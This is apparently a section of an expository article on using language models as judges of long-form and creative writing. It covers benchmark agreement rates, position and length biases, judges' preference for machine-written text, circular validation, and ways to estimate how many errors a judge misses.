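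Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared model judges with experts on 1,944 items. The texts included research reports, surveys and other documents as well as stories, and averaged about 9,250 tokens, or very roughly 7,000 words. The best combination of model and instructions agreed with the experts 67% of the time, and the average over all 32 combinations was 56%.

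The researchers compare this average with 50% for guessing, but some results were far below 50%. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts on the structure of surveys only 23% of the time. The scoring counted a tie as wrong unless the experts also had a tie. It also counted refusals and texts too long for the model as wrong, so the average combines bad verdicts with missing ones. The judges' accuracy generally fell as texts got longer for surveys and for one of the two sets of research reports, but not for creative writing.

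### What readers prefer

Another way to test a judge is to see whether it can predict which story people like more. Fein and colleagues built LitBench from stories on a Reddit writing forum. They paired stories written for the same prompt and kept a pair only if the later story had clearly more upvotes, so its lead couldn't come from being visible for longer. The test set has 2,480 pairs, and the stories average 550 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the prompted judges, picked the more popular story 73% of the time.

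The researchers also trained small models on 43,827 other pairs. One kind gives each story a score r, and training reduces

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with r as the logarithm of a story's strength. Training therefore pushes the popular story's score above the other's. The best of these models reached 78%, so a small model with relevant training did better than a much larger one with a prompt.

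Both kinds of judge did worse on new machine-written stories. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then selected the stories that the trained judge rated best and worst for each prompt. Readers hired online chose the top-rated story 57% of the time and the bottom-rated one 41% of the time. Claude's choices were no better than chance.

Even 57% is a weak result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be very different. If the judge's scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest are on average about 4.7 standard deviations apart. With that gap, a 57 to 41 split implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between the judge's score and how much a single reader likes a story, assuming readers' liking is also normally distributed. Taste varies too much for any judge to predict one reader's choices very well, but success on popular Reddit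 stories clearly didn't carry over to this task.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which the judge had to find the preferred story in each of 1,133 groups of four. GPT-4o was the best existing judge, at 66.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Four of the eight specialized scoring models scored below 25%, so they tended to favor stories the benchmark had marked as worse. A model that the researchers trained reached 75.0%.

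### Order, length and familiar prose

A judge's choice between two texts can depend on which comes first. Chen and colleagues swapped the texts in pairs of creative writing and counted how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times. Such a pair gets one right answer and one wrong answer, so it contributes 50% to accuracy over both orders. If a share c of pairs is contradictory and the judge is right on a share a of the others, then

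accuracy over both orders = c/2 + (1 − c)a.

The last column of the table solves this for a, assuming no ties or failed runs.

| Judge | Contradictory pairs | Accuracy over both orders | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 63.9% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
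| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its choice when the order of the two texts was swapped, but it was right only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice on most pairs, yet it was the most accurate judge on the pairs where its choice stayed the same. The usual correction is to ask in both orders and either average the results or treat a contradiction as a tie. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, tests its judges on every LitBench pair in both orders. This removes the advantage of position but gives no verdict on pairs where the two answers conflict, so an evaluator using DeepSeek-V4-Flash would get a usable choice on only 38% of pairs.

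A judge can also learn to use length as a proxy for quality. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data, the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. A judge trained on pairs without length balancing strongly favored the longer story in most cases. They corrected this by removing pairs until the more popular story was shorter as often as it was longer. This may overcorrect slightly, since some readers probably do enjoy longer stories more.

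A long text can also impress a judge by covering topics related to a question while saying little about the question itself. In one case that Chen and colleagues describe, a chemist asked how to simulate an electric field when the direction of a molecule was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on that problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Balancing lengths wouldn't fix this, but a checklist with the user's actual question at the top might.

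Model judges may also prefer machine writing. Xia and colleagues found that existing judges did significantly worse when the preferred story was by a person and the rejected ones were by models. They attribute this to models favoring text like their own. The judge they trained did better on these comparisons, but about 30,000 of its training pairs matched a human story with a model's rewrite of it and labeled the human one as better, so it may have learned partly to recognize human writing.

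A judge can prefer machine writing in general, not only its own. Beluga-13B gave average scores of 3.42 to stories by people, 3.84 to its own stories, and 4.01 and 4.08 to those of two larger models. The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different developer than the writing model, as the NarraWorld study did. This helps less if models from different developers write alike, so the evaluator should also test the judge on pairs in which people preferred the human text. The evaluator should also remove authorship labels, because Haverals and Martin found that labels sway models even more than people.

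### Circular tests

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with human ratings, but those ratings can be poor. The NarraWorld study shows how much this matters for error searches. It ran the checker from *Lost in Stories* on 36 stories and compared the results with a list of errors that human readers had found. The checker reported eight errors, four of which were on the human list, and missed one other error on that list. If the human list is taken at face value, the other four reports were false alarms.

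The human list was doubtful, though. The two readers of each story agreed on seven errors in total and disagreed on another eleven, which only one of them had marked. A coordinator settled the disagreements, but the final list had only five errors, so the coordinator must also have dropped some that both readers had marked. Careful readers also miss contradictions, so some of the four "false alarms" may have been real errors that only the checker found. The totals don't show whether they were.

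Human ratings sometimes depend partly on models' judgments. For *StoryAlign*, four language models scored the machine-written stories and voted on the best one. People then verified the result, and chose for themselves only where the models strongly disagreed. People probably confirm a reasonable choice more often than they would have made it on their own, so a high score on this benchmark partly measures agreement with those four models.

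The risk grows when developers use the judge to improve the writer. Articles scored low for interest and coherence on Jain's checklist, so Jain rewrote the prompt for generating them. In the new prompt, Jain asked for enough length, thorough detail and comprehensive evidence, which closely follows the checklist question that mattered most for articles. Quality as measured by the framework then rose by 16%. The articles may have improved, since more evidence is often useful, but a model prompted with the judge's criteria can also score higher without writing better. Only readers who haven't seen the checklist could tell which happened.

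In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) tried to generate stories whose suspense or humour rises and falls as it does in stories by people. For each passage, a model wrote six drafts, and GPT-5.4-mini scored them from 0 to 100 and picked the one closest to a target score. The same judge then measured how well the finished story followed the human pattern. The method reduced the error by 12% to 35%.

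Some of that reduction could come from selection alone. Suppose all six drafts are exactly as suspenseful as the target requires, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. One draft would appear to miss the target by 8 points on average, and the best of six by only 1.8. The story would seem much closer to the target even though no draft was better than another. Errors of this size are plausible, because when ten people rated the same kind of material, the researchers found that differences of less than 10 points in the judge's scores were hard to distinguish in human responses. A second judge not used to choose the drafts would give a fairer measurement, and blinded readers would be better still.

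### Checking a quoted contradiction

Supporters of model judges can reply that people don't have to trust an error search. If the judge quotes the conflicting passages, a person can check them in seconds, and a program can confirm that the quotations occur in the text. Quoting works very well for Miriam's letter. Anyone who sees the three sentences about the roof, July and 1 June side by side will agree that Edwin Marsh has broken his promise, even if they distrust language models.

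It works less well in long stories, because something between the two passages may explain the conflict. In one story by the NarraWorld system, a sketchbook has a green cover and later a blue one. The two sentences are easy to compare, but a person also has to check that the artist didn't buy a new sketchbook in between. Searching the text for "sketchbook" would take a minute or two. But if the conflict is about what a character knew or whether somebody was lying, the person may have to read several chapters.

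Quoting passages doesn't help with scores for qualities such as surprise or style, which may not depend on any one passage. Three people examined each of 100 explanations that Beluga-13B gave for its ratings, and marked 31% as failing to support their claims with references to the story. Even a well-supported explanation may not give the actual reason for the score. Asking the models to explain their ratings barely changed the ratings.

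People may also accept a plausible complaint too easily. Ho and colleagues, for example, saw each complaint before deciding whether it was justified. An evaluator can test for this by mixing in a few invented complaints and counting how many the checkers accept.

Checking the errors a judge reports doesn't show how many it missed, but the evaluator can estimate that number by planting errors in the text before the judge reads it. Suppose a judge reports 40 unplanted errors in ten 10,000-word stories, and a person confirms 30 of them. Checking all 40 takes 80 minutes at two minutes each, while reading the stories would take nearly seven hours. If the judge also found 12 of 20 planted errors, it finds about 60% of errors, so the stories probably contain about 50 real ones. Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true detection rate could be between 36% and 81%, so there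 could be between 37 and 83 real errors. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.
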